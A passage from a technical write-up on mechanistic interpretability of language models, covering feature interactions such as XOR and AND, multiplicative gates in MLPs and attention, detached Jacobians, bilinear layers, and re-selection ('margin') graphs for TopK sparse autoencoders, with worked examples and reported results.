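The scheme does not distinguish XOR from addition. Removing one feature from (1, 1) changes XOR by 1, and so does adding one feature to (0, 0). Noising and denoising would therefore both find the edges, and the rule would label them ADDER, even though XOR has the largest mixed difference of the three functions in absolute value. The label means only that changing either input alone changes the output in both runs.

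### Backup components

Chen and colleagues found that OR gates in the Mary and John circuit nearly always joined components with the same function. For example, an attention head that steers the model away from the repeated name received edges from several induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of a token and attend to the token that followed. AND gates usually joined components with different functions, such as the duplicate-token and previous-token heads that an induction head needs.

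Redundancy also explains why removing the eleven GPT-2 heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation* together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The difference has the same sign as in OR, but the heads are only partly redundant, since removing some of them individually did have an effect.

A backup that takes over is slightly different from two causes that are both active all the time. Suppose a is the main component and b provides a backup that activates only when a is missing:

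f(a, b) = a + ReLU(2b − 2a − 1).

This circuit also computes OR at the four inputs. At (1, 1), the backup term is off, so the Jacobian is (1, 0). The first-order prediction for removing a is −1, but the true effect is 0 because the backup switches on. The Jacobian overstates the effect of removing the main component and shows no edge for its backup. In the earlier OR circuit, both edges were missing at (1, 1).

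A component with a large first-order score but almost no effect when removed may have a backup, so it may be worth removing it together with components that do the same job. This mismatch isn't proof of a backup, because other kinds of nonlinearity can produce it. If neither of two redundant components has a slope or an effect alone, there is no mismatch, and only removing both or using a corrupted run would reveal the redundancy.

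### Do language models represent XORs?

If language models routinely computed the XOR of unrelated features, interactions between features would be very common. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024), Sam Marks reports an experiment that seemed to show that they do. He took true and false statements about cities, half of them containing the word "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. He then trained linear probes, which classify inputs using a weighted sum of activations, on one layer of LLaMA-2-13B. A probe detected with almost perfect accuracy whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, although this XOR has no obvious use in the model.

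This is surprising because a weighted sum of a and b cannot separate the XOR cases. If the four combinations are equally common, its best accuracy is 75%, achieved by predicting OR, which is wrong only for (1, 1). A threshold on a + b does separate the AND cases perfectly, so a successful probe for AND is little evidence that the model has combined the features.

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) demonstrate the contrast in two Pythia models, using statements such as "A is true. B is false. C is true." They trained a probe for the truth of each letter, then tried to predict logical combinations from the probes' scores. A linear function of the scores was enough for AND at all six layers they tested in each model. XOR needed products of two scores, and the XOR of all three letters needed products of three. The experiment used only these three scores, so it doesn't show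 whether the full activations contain a direction for XOR.

Such a direction does not require a dedicated XOR feature. Let h(a, b) be the activation vector for each of the four combinations, ignoring all other variation. If the vector's mixed difference,

h(1, 1) − h(1, 0) − h(0, 1) + h(0, 0),

is zero, no linear probe can separate XOR. If it has any component outside the plane spanned by the separate effects of a and b, some probe can separate XOR perfectly, however small that component is. A near-perfect probe is therefore evidence that a and b interact somewhere earlier in the network, but not that they interact strongly.

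A commenter on Marks's post suggested that two features, a and b, may share attention heads or neurons, so that the model represents feature a slightly differently when b is present. For example, an attention head that carries both has to divide its attention between them. Marks's results are consistent with a weak effect, since "not" and "Alice" were visible in the first and third principal components of the activations, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth onwards.

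The effect is also less reliable than the first experiment suggested. Another commenter ran a similar test on a different model, using product reviews, and reported with low confidence that the XOR probe reached at most 75% accuracy, while probes for the separate features exceeded 90%. A third commenter tested Pythia-70m and found accuracy above 75% only in the last layer at one point in training. Marks's first dataset was small, with about 2,400 training statements for 5,120 activation dimensions, and some of his other probes scored well below 50% because of how he had split the data. Those low scores did not appear when he repeated the test with 10,000 inputs.

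Hänni and colleagues suggest that XORs may be readable by accident, since their random layers contain unused ANDs and XOR is a + b − 2ab, where ab is the AND. Marks had tested a version of this idea by shuffling LLaMA's weights. "Alice" and "not" remained readable, but accuracy on their XOR was no better than the 75% baseline. Random weights alone therefore don't explain his result, although the theorem assumes sparse features and a very wide layer, which the shuffled model may not have. Incidental interactions among features that the trained model uses seem more likely to me than a general tendency to compute XORs, but nobody has isolated the cause.

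If XORs were as prominent as the original features, linear probes should often fail on new data. A probe trained to detect a on examples without b could just as well learn a XOR b, which equals a on those examples but is the opposite of a when b is present. In practice, probes often generalise reasonably well. Newgas suggests that training that penalises large weights will usually favour a, because in the dense circuit reading a requires weights of at most 4, while reading a XOR b requires weights of up to 13.3.

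An XOR that a probe can read might also have no effect on the rest of the model. One could test this by removing the mixed difference from the activations at (1, 1), leaving the separate effects of a and b intact, and measuring whether any later feature changes. The probe's accuracy is not evidence of such an effect, because the probe may read the activations in a way that the rest of the model does not.

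## Multiplicative gates in feedforward layers and attention

The AND, OR and XOR circuits above combine features by applying thresholds to weighted sums. Most current language models can also multiply two quantities directly. A *gate* is a quantity that scales another. A gate near 0 blocks the other quantity, and a gate of 1 leaves it unchanged. In the simplest case, the product ab, b is the gate for a. Gates occur in both main parts of a transformer, the MLP (or feedforward) blocks and the attention heads.

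### Gated linear units

The gated linear unit (GLU) comes from Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*. Each hidden unit computes two weighted sums of the same input x, passes one of them through a sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and multiplies the results:

h = u · σ(g), where u = w·x and g = v·x.

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, put such units into a transformer's MLP blocks and tried other functions for σ. ReGLU uses ReLU, and SwiGLU uses Swish, which multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input. With parameters and computation held equal, every gated version predicted missing text better than a plain ReLU block. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement. SwiGLU is now the most widely used variant, according to *Prox* (2026), which lists Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Mistral among the models that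 use it. Much of the evidence so far comes from Pythia and GPT-2, which use plain GELU blocks.

Suppose feature j has activation a_j and adds p_j·a_j to u and q_j·a_j to g. The product rule gives

∂h/∂a_j = p_j · σ(g) + q_j · u · σ′(g).

The term p_j·σ(g) is the *value path*: the feature's contribution to the value, scaled by how far the gate is open. The other term is the *gate path*: how fast the feature opens or closes the gate, multiplied by the value behind it. For a whole block with output matrix P, the Jacobian is

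J = P · [diag(σ(g)) · W + diag(u ⊙ σ′(g)) · V],

where W and V hold the value and gate weights of all the units and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

Dauphin and colleagues derived the same two terms because they were interested in training. Gradients pass through an open gate along the value path without shrinking, which helps a deep network learn. The terms matter for interpretability because each path's slope depends on the other path. A plain ReLU block is exactly linear while the same units stay active. A ReGLU unit with an open gate computes u × g, so its slopes change as the input changes, even when no unit switches on or off.

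### A closed gate hides a strong connection

Take a ReGLU unit in which feature a supplies the value and feature b controls the gate:

h = 5a · ReLU(10b − 10).

With a fixed at 2, the unit behaves as follows:

| b | Gate | Output | Slope in a (value path) | Slope in b (gate path) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 100 |
| 1.3 | 3 | 30 | 15 | 100 |

At b = 0.9 the Jacobian is (0, 0), so a map drawn from it has no edges into this unit. Raising b by 0.2 increases the output from 0 to 10 and the derivative with respect to a from 0 to 5.

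When a smooth gate is nearly closed, the Jacobian entries are small but not zero. If sigmoid(60b − 60) replaces the ReLU, the slopes at b = 0.9 are about 0.012 in a and 1.5 in b. Based on these slopes, raising b to 1.1 should add 0.3 to the output, but the actual increase is 9.95.

The AND circuit ReLU(2a + 2b − 3) also has a zero Jacobian when it is off, but a large enough a can switch it on without b, whereas no value of a can open the multiplicative gate. Varying a over any range gives a flat line when b is 0.9 and a line with slope 5 when b is 1.1. Both lines are straight, so Farnik and colleagues' experiment, which varies one latent at a time, would count both as linear, even though b determines whether a has any effect.

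In real gates, most features have some weight in both W and V, so a single feature can contribute to both the value and the gate. A Swish gate also never closes completely for negative inputs. As the input becomes more negative, the gate falls to about −0.28 and then returns towards zero, so it can multiply the value by a small negative number and reverse its sign.

### Attention has the same structure

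An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes a *query* for the current token, and a *key* and a *value* for that token and each earlier one. The dot product of the query and a key, divided by a constant, is the attention *score*. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values.

Queries and keys are both linear functions of the activations at their positions. If feature i has activation a_i at the query position and feature j has activation b_j at the key position, the score is

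s = Σ_i Σ_j a_i · b_j · S_ij + bias terms,

as *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes it out for SAE latents. S_ij depends only on the head's weights and the two feature directions, if one ignores position and holds the normalisation of the activations fixed. The score is *bilinear*: it is linear in the query's features when the key is fixed, and linear in the key's features when the query is fixed. Every term in the double sum is a product, like ab.

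Softmax then turns scores into gates. With attention weight A_k on token k, value v_k and head output o = Σ A_k·v_k, the output's slope with respect to a score is

∂o/∂s_k = A_k · (v_k − o).

This slope is tiny when the head barely attends to token k, because A_k is near zero. It is also tiny when the head attends almost entirely to token k, because the output is then nearly equal to v_k. In either state, the scores seem hardly to matter if we look only at the Jacobian.

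Suppose an attention head attends to two tokens. Token 1 has value 10 and score 10qk − 5, where q is a feature of the query and k is a feature of token 1's key. Token 2 has value 0 and score 0.

| q | k | Attention to token 1 | Output | Slope in q | Slope in k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 9.93 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

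The head's output is very close to 10 times q AND k. When both features are present, removing either one lowers the output by 9.87, but the Jacobian predicts a drop of only 0.66. The value at token 1 is a third factor, since the match between q and k would have no effect if both tokens had the same value.

### What frozen attention patterns leave out

Attribution graphs leave out more than the Jacobian does, because they hold the attention weights fixed, which removes the gate path entirely. In the last row of the table, a graph would trace the whole output of 9.93 to the value at token 1 and give q and k no edges. The advantage is that the remaining map is linear and the edges into each feature add up exactly. The graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended to the first token.

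Ameisen and colleagues list this among the main limitations of their method and say that it makes the graphs for many prompts essentially useless. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model predicted this word because it followed "Aunt" earlier in the prompt. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, without showing how the model identified option B as correct.

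### Splitting attention scores into pairs of features

Since the attention score is a sum of products, one can calculate how much each pair of features contributes to it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They wrote the activations at the query and key positions as sums of SAE features, a bias and a reconstruction error. They then multiplied out the two sums, which gives terms that add up to the exact score, and ranked the terms by size.

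They also had to identify the heads responsible for each edge. Information can travel between features several layers apart through many chains of heads, whose number grows exponentially with the distance. They therefore trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between adjacent layers, so that each path along an edge passes through at most one head. A head's share of an edge is the product of the two features' activations, a fixed weight for how strongly the head carries one feature's direction into the other's, and the attention between the two positions.

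For "Aunt Sally", the important heads seem to combine a general search for names with a specific search for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only in these heads' key computations, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many, which suggests that later heads were compensating for the missing ones.

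A list of feature pairs shows which query features match which key features, while separate lists for the query and the key would contain the same features without showing the matches. In a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", after the second "Aunt Mary", a feature for "Mary" in the query matched a feature for "the token after Mary" in the key, and features for names of aunts and uncles matched each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt or uncle", were weak.

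The clearest interaction was in a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. In the attribution graphs for both "yellow" and "red", the features that led to the answer received input from the "banana" token, and the small differences between those inputs did not explain why the answers differed. But different heads carried the information. Concordance heads, as the paper calls them, attended to "banana" when the colour was right, and discordance heads did so when it was wrong. Together, the banana and yellow features raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while the banana and red features did the reverse. Suppressing a yellow feature and adding a red one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

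In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the correct option. Part of this response came from the query's bias, which suggests that the heads tend to attend to correct answers regardless of the question. Reconstruction errors obscured the earlier steps, so the paper does not fully trace how the model identified the correct answer.

Kamath and colleagues describe several other limits:

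- The pairs explain a token's score, but its attention weight also depends on the scores of every other token. A head may attend to one word because something suppressed another, and finding such suppression still takes manual inspection.
- The examples ignore position. Many models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on where the tokens are, so the same two features can match strongly at one distance and weakly at another.
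- Using SAEs at every layer means that edges through MLP blocks are no longer linear, as they are with transcoders. These edges may hold only for the prompt at hand.

The number of terms is also a difficulty, because a single score has 10,000 feature pairs when 100 features are active at each position. Sometimes very few of these pairs matter, as in an example from *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) where one pair is much stronger than any other. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead group the matches by looking for small subspaces in which queries and keys align when they share a property such as a semantic category.

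A breakdown of attention scores can also include position. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) divided the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into simple pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. They then wrote each attention score as a sum over pairs of query and key pieces, with every term including the rotation for the distance between the tokens. One pair, whose two pieces were active on nearly all tokens, raised attention to recent tokens in several heads. Of the query pieces they tested, only this pair's greatly reduced attention to recent tokens when removed. The same query piece also matched a key piece for punctuation and line breaks, mostly at longer distances. An interaction can be spread over several heads, so an analysis of one head would capture only part of it.

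### Linear maps that are exact at one input

Defenders of Jacobians can point to a result that seems to answer much of this criticism. In some networks, the Jacobian reproduces the output exactly. If a ReLU network has no biases, then

f(x) = J(x) · x.

Each ReLU multiplies its input by 1 or 0, so at any given input, a ReLU network without biases is a product of matrices, and that product is the Jacobian. With biases, the Jacobian times the input generally doesn't equal the output. For example, ReLU(a − 1) has slope 1 at a = 3, so the slope times the input is 3, but the output is 2.

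Multiplying a language model's ordinary Jacobian by its input embeddings does not reproduce its output. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) restores this property by holding the MLP gates, the attention weights and the denominators that normalise activations fixed during differentiation. Each operation then has the form A(x)·x, where A(x) is a matrix computed from the input and treated as a constant. The resulting *detached Jacobian* has one matrix per input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and summing gives the model's final output vector with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. The method worked for Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters and required no training.

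A few directions account for most of the matrices' effect, and Golden could often translate these directions into sensible words. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", the words included "bridge" and "highway", along with likely next words such as "only" and "most". In a comment on the Jacobian lens, Golden argues that maps of this kind capture exactly how a network computes a representation for a particular input, with no higher-order terms.

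This is correct for a particular input, and the matrices follow the paths that values actually take through the model. But matching a function exactly at one input is weak evidence that a map describes the function. For any function with output y at a nonzero input x, the matrix yxᵀ/‖x‖² turns x into y exactly, however nonlinear the function is. Many other matrices do too, and they differ in their predictions for other inputs.

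The product ab shows this at a = 3 and b = 2:

| Map | Map × input | Remove a | Remove b | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values for ab | 6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Ordinary Jacobian, (2, 3) | 12 | −6 | −6 | −12 |
| b held fixed as the gate, (2, 0) | 6 | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| a held fixed as the gate, (0, 3) | 6 | 0 | −6 | −6 |

Holding either a or b fixed gives a map that reproduces the output exactly but predicts that removing the fixed feature has no effect. The two maps therefore differ on which feature matters. The ordinary Jacobian correctly predicts the effect of removing either feature alone, but it doesn't reproduce the output. It gives 12 because doubling both inputs of a product quadruples the output, whereas f(x) = J(x)·x holds only when doubling the input doubles the output.

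The higher-order terms are in the dependence of A(x) on x, which the detached Jacobian method deliberately leaves out. In the example, A is (b, 0), and the interaction consists entirely of A changing with b.

Bias-free ReLU networks have a milder version of the problem, because the linear map given by the Jacobian is exact throughout a region of inputs and fails only outside it. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂) at (3, −2), the Jacobian (1, 1) gives the correct output of 1. But using it to predict the effect of setting x₁ to 0 gives a drop of 3, when the output actually falls by 1, because the new input is outside the region.

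With frozen gates, there is no region around the input where the linear map stays exact. Golden describes the map as only "pointwise" linear and notes that it can be extremely different a short distance away. Golden argues that this matters less for language models because their inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens, so there is little need to study points in between. This is a fair response to concerns about tiny changes to the embeddings, but it doesn't address the changes that interpretability researchers care about, such as replacing "yellow" with "red" or deleting a feature in a middle layer, because those also change the gates and the attention weights.

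The paper does use a map on new inputs in a pilot experiment. Golden computed the detached Jacobian of a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and mixed the result into that layer's activations. In the three published examples, from three models, the generated text turned to the Golden Gate Bridge. The map evidently contains information about the bridge that still affects the output when the map is applied to a different prompt. But the experiment applied one prompt's map to another prompt, so it doesn't show how the model's own map would have changed with the prompt.

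Comparing detached Jacobians across inputs would be more informative. One could compute one with a feature present and another with it removed. The entries that change would show which value paths the feature gates.

### Bilinear layers

If a GLU has no σ, the change in its map follows a simple rule. The layer becomes

h = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx),

and is called *bilinear*. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, show that the weights of such a layer give the strength of every pairwise interaction, without any data. Hidden unit n computes (w_n·x)(v_n·x), which is a weighted sum of the products x_i·x_j. The weights form a three-dimensional array, or tensor, with entries

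B_nij = ½(w_ni · v_nj + w_nj · v_ni).

Averaging the two orders doesn't change the output because x_i·x_j equals x_j·x_i. Each output feature has a symmetric *interaction matrix* Q, which is the sum of the tensor's slices weighted by how strongly each hidden unit contributes to that feature. The feature's value is xᵀQx.

If x is a sum of feature directions d_i with activations a_i, the output is the sum of a_i·a_j·(d_iᵀQd_j) over all pairs. Removing features i and j then has a mixed difference of exactly

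2 · a_i · a_j · (d_iᵀQd_j),

whichever other features are present. The product abc would break this rule, but a single bilinear layer cannot compute it. The Jacobian of the output is 2xᵀQ, so Q also specifies how every slope changes from one input to the next.

An interaction matrix for a large dictionary has far too many entries to read. Pearce and colleagues simplify it by *eigendecomposition*, which rewrites the output as a sum of squares:

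xᵀQx = Σ λ_i · (v_i·x)².

The v_i are perpendicular directions called eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue λ_i gives the size and sign of its direction's contribution. For ab, the eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and the sum of squares is ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)². Curved units can use this identity to compute a product.

The paper finds the same pattern in a real model, a six-layer bilinear transformer with 33 million parameters trained on children's stories. One SAE latent after an MLP block is active on negations such as "not" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to come next. Its strongest interactions are between features for negation and features that promote negative words, and neither kind has much effect alone. The interaction matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. When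 a negation feature is also present, the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue dominates. The researchers say they cherry-picked this example. An approximation using only these two eigenvectors has a correlation with the latent's activation of 0.66 overall and 0.76 on inputs where the latent is active.

Other latents are often about as simple. In three bilinear transformers with up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75 with most latents, again counting only inputs where the latent was active. But the result depends heavily on the SAE. For one layer, training the SAE 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59 but barely improved the SAE's reconstruction error.

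Interpretations of image classifiers can be checked against a known answer. One model had to label a handwritten digit "true" if it resembled a hidden target image or that image's negative. The weights had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector was a picture of the target. Earlier work solved the same puzzle on a different architecture, but needed the original dataset and a hint.

The accuracy cost is small in the published comparisons. Lower loss is better:

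| Comparison | ReLU | ReGLU | Bilinear | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer, equal training steps | 1.677 | 1.645 | 1.648 | 1.636 |
| Pearce and colleagues, equal data | – | 1.332 | 1.337 | 1.321 |
| Pearce and colleagues, equal training time | – | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

With equal data, the SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's final loss in 6% fewer passes through the data. Both models had only about 30 million parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about the largest systems. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) reports that bilinear layers perform worse than SwiGLU in some settings and proposes a different activation function that closes the gap while keeping much of the structure in the weights.

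Existing models are a bigger obstacle than accuracy. The tensor B does not exist for a layer with a nonlinear gate. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that nearly all deployed models have such gates, so a bilinear model has to be trained from scratch. Pearce and colleagues tried to use less compute by converting TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters. They gradually made its Swish function linear over 120 million tokens of training, then trained it on another 280 million. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than with the same amount of ordinary training, and the gap was still shrinking.

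Reading interactions from the weights also works best for one layer at a time. Two bilinear layers in a row produce products of up to four features, and the number of possible products multiplies with each further layer. Softmax attention between the layers is not a polynomial. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) describes transformers that replace softmax attention with the product of two linear attention patterns, and reports that they perform comparably to standard transformers on language tasks. The whole model can then be written as a single tensor, but in a deep network that tensor is too large to compute, so the paper uses the smaller tensors of the individual layers.

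## Thresholds that large changes cross

A product makes the Jacobian's prediction wrong when two features change together, but a threshold can do so when only one changes. For example, ReLU(a − 1) has slope 1 at a = 3, so the first-order prediction is that setting a to 0 lowers the output by 3. The output actually drops by 2, because it stops changing once a falls below 1.

The two errors can occur separately or together, as these functions show at a = 3 and b = 2:

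| Function | Remove a: true | Predicted | Remove both: true | Predicted | Mixed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(a − 1) + b | −2 | −3 | −4 | −5 | 0 |
| ab | −6 | −6 | −6 | −12 | 6 |
| ReLU(a + b − 4) | −1 | −3 | −1 | −5 | 1 |

In the first row, a crosses a threshold of its own and doesn't interact with b. The mixed difference is zero because it compares the joint effect with the true single effects rather than the predicted ones. In the last row, the threshold applies to the sum of a and b, so the function has both problems.

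A TopK SAE adds a less familiar kind of threshold. A latent is active only if its score is positive and among the k highest, so the cutoff depends on the other latents' scores. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), which examines whether latents stay active when a text is reworded, points out that a latent can become inactive because others now score higher, even if the evidence for it is as strong as before. Its activation then jumps from roughly the cutoff to zero, whereas a ReLU unit's activation would fall to zero continuously.

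### What removing one latent does to the next layer

Li measured how often such jumps occur in published SAEs for Pythia models. Each test used two SAEs at adjacent layers of the residual stream, separated by one transformer block. In the five public TopK pairs, each SAE has 32,768 latents and keeps 16 or 32 active at each position. At 512 positions in held-out text, Li multiplied the activation of each active upstream latent, one at a time, by 0, 0.5 or 0.9 and recorded how the downstream latents changed.

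Setting one latent to zero changed which downstream latents were active in 74 to 89% of cases, depending on the pair. Even multiplying it by 0.9 did so in 19 to 25% of cases. When zeroing a latent changed the active set, the latents that entered or left the set accounted for an average of 73 to 84% of the squared change in activations. Such a latent's activation typically changed about 6 to 10 times as much as its score.

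Farnik and colleagues found that the Jacobian correctly predicted the effect of a large change for more than 97% of pairs of latents. This is compatible with changes in the active set, because few latents have to cross the cutoff for the set to change. For the Pythia-70m pair at layers 3 and 4, Li's counts imply that about one of the 16 active latents drops out per intervention. A test on pairs of active latents would count the other 15 as successes and leave out any latent that newly became active. Farnik and colleagues also found pairs with a near-zero slope but a large effect, probably because a latent dropped out of the active set.

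### Selecting again

Li defines a latent's *margin* as the distance its score would have to move, with all other scores fixed, before the latent entered or left the active set. If p_j is the score of latent j and θ_k is the kth largest score, the margin is

- p_j − max(θ_{k+1}, 0) if the latent is active
- p_j − max(θ_k, 0) if it is inactive.

It is positive for active latents and negative for inactive ones.

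Take the scores 2.0, 0.3, 1.5 and 0.9 with k = 2. The third latent is active with a margin of 0.6, and the fourth is inactive with a margin of −0.6. Suppose that removing an upstream latent lowers the third score by 0.4 and raises the fourth by 0.4:

| Latent | Score before | Score after | Activation before | True activation after | Predicted with the old selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
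| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |

Neither score changes by as much as its margin, but the two move towards each other and their order reverses. The last column shows the result an ordinary attribution graph between SAEs would give. It adds the predicted score changes to the latents that were already active and ignores the other latents. Its error is 86% of the size of the true change, even though every predicted score is exactly right.

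The remedy is to add the predicted change to *every* score and then apply the TopK rule again. With p for the scores, z for the activations and Δp for the first-order change in the scores, the two predictions are

- standard graph: z + Δp, for the originally active latents only
- margin graph: TopK(p + Δp).

Li proves that the margin graph is exact if the block is linear along the path of the change, meaning that half the change in the upstream latent has exactly half the effect. The predicted scores are then correct, so applying the TopK rule to them gives the correct activations. Any error in the margin graph therefore comes from curvature in the block. The standard graph can fail badly even on a linear block, where its relative error is at least the square root of the share of the squared change that falls on entering latents. In the example this share is 1.3²/(1.5² + 1.3²) = 0.43, so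 the error is at least 0.65.

Real blocks are not linear, but selecting again still removes most of the error. The table gives the median size of the error divided by the size of the true change, so predicting no change would score 1:

| SAE pair | Zeroed: standard | Zeroed: margin | × 0.5: standard | × 0.5: margin | × 0.9: standard | × 0.9: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, layers 3 and 4, TopK | 0.739 | 0.121 | 0.702 | 0.042 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
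| Pythia-160m, layers 6 and 7, TopK | 0.774 | 0.032 | 0.759 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Pythia-70m-deduped, layers 3 and 4, TopK | 0.794 | 0.128 | 0.781 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-70m-deduped, layers 3 and 4, ReLU | 0.075 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

For the TopK pairs, halving a latent causes almost as large an error in the standard graph as removing it. A swap at the cutoff produces a jump of about the same size however small the change that caused it. The error at 0.9 looks tiny mainly because the typical intervention at that strength causes no swap.

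Including all latents but comparing their new scores with the old cutoff still gives large errors. In the example, the old cutoff is 1.5, and neither 1.1 nor 1.3 reaches it, so only the first latent would stay active. On the Pythia-70m pair, this method had a median error of 0.516 over all three strengths, compared with 0.564 for the standard graph and 0.033 for the margin graph. Given the true number of latents that entered, ranking latents by predicted score, which combines their margins with their predicted increases, identified 85% of them. Choosing the latents with the smallest margins alone identified 43%, and choosing those with the largest predicted increases alone identified 3%.

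### Separating the cutoff from the block's curvature

Li also tested two published corrections that make the predicted scores more accurate. The *softmax correction* recomputes the attention weights after the change and approximates the rest of the block to first order. *Integrated gradients* averages the gradient along the path of the change. With either correction, one can keep the old selection or select again.

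When one latent was removed on the Pythia-70m pair, the softmax correction alone lowered the standard graph's error only from 0.739 to 0.731. With the correction and a repeated selection, the error was 0.072, compared with 0.121 for the margin graph. Better scores therefore help little while the selection is wrong, but once the selection can change, the attention weights account for a good part of the remaining error.

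Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, so with enough points along the path they give the exact change in every score. Repeating the selection with the resulting scores therefore gives nearly exact activations. With five points, the median error over all three strengths was 0.000028.

These corrections don't save time at the scale of the experiment. On a data-centre GPU, computing a margin graph for the 48 interventions at one position took 10.3 milliseconds, while rerunning the block for all 48 took 2.9 milliseconds. Recomputing is therefore better when only the new activations are needed. The corrections are more useful here for finding where the first-order error comes from.

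### Where the advantage shrinks

The ReLU pair in the table is the best evidence that the cutoff causes most of the problem. The model and layers are the same as in the row above, but the standard graph's error is 0.075 instead of 0.794. Removing a latent still moved some downstream latent across zero in 69% of cases, but those crossings made up only 5% of the squared change, because a ReLU latent is already close to zero when it switches off.

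The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the two releases differ in training code and amount of data, and the ReLU SAE has about 87 active latents per position instead of 16. Removing one of 87 is probably a smaller change, which would help any first-order method. The margin graph's error is also lower on the ReLU pair (0.022 against 0.128), as expected if the changes were smaller.

As noted earlier, predictions that select again get worse as more latents change together. The margin graph also loses its lead over the standard graph, as the median errors on the Pythia-70m pair at layers 3 and 4 show:

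| Latents removed | Standard graph | Margin graph | Integrated gradients, selecting again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.685 | 0.347 | 0.0004 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.425 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 0.578 | 0.498 | 0.003 |
| 16 | 0.631 | 0.670 | 0.124 |

The last row describes removing all 16 active latents, which is a drastic change. On SAEs that Li trained with k = 32, the margin graph still had the lower error at 16 latents (0.458 against 0.551), but its error also grew as more latents were removed. The low errors in the last column show that the margin graph's error comes from the predicted scores. The margin graph adds up separate first-order effects, so it misses any interaction inside the block.

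The margin graph does capture interactions that the TopK rule creates. In the four-latent example, suppose that removing either of two upstream latents lowers the third latent's score by 0.4, and removing both lowers it by 0.8. After one removal, the third latent is still active at 1.1. After both removals, its score is 0.7, so it switches off and the fourth latent replaces it at 0.9. The scores are additive, yet the mixed difference is −0.7 for the third latent's activation and 0.9 for the fourth's. The margin graph would predict both differences correctly without second derivatives.

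Li bounds the error in each latent's predicted score. If the Jacobian changes by at most L per unit of distance along the change v, the error is at most the length of the latent's encoder vector times L‖v‖²/2. Doubling the change therefore quadruples the bound. A latent whose predicted margin is larger than this bound must be on the predicted side of the cutoff. In practice L has to be estimated, which Li did from Jacobians at three points, while also limiting the size of the change. For single latents, the resulting rule accepted 59 to 87% of the predictions about whether a downstream latent would be active, and all the accepted predictions were correct. For removals of several latents at once, it accepted at most 7%.

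### Better activations, worse predictions of the output

If the margin graph predicts the next layer's latents much better, it should also predict the model's behaviour better. Li tested this on subject–verb agreement, using Pythia-70m and 200 prompts such as "The author near the cabinets". For each prompt, Li measured the score of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one. Li changed one latent at layer 3, recorded how this difference changed, and then tried to reproduce that effect by writing the activations each graph predicted into layer 4. Li kept the SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the activation vector that its latents don't account for, at its value from before the latent was changed.

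| Activations written into layer 4 | Mean error in the verb-score difference |
|---|---|
| Standard graph | 0.146 |
| Standard graph plus random new latents | 0.185 |
| No change | 0.237 |
| Exact activations | 0.269 |
| Margin graph | 0.285 |

The margin graph did worse than predicting no effect at all. Predictions from the exact latent activations were almost as bad, so the error comes mainly from what the latents leave out, not from the graph mispredicting them.

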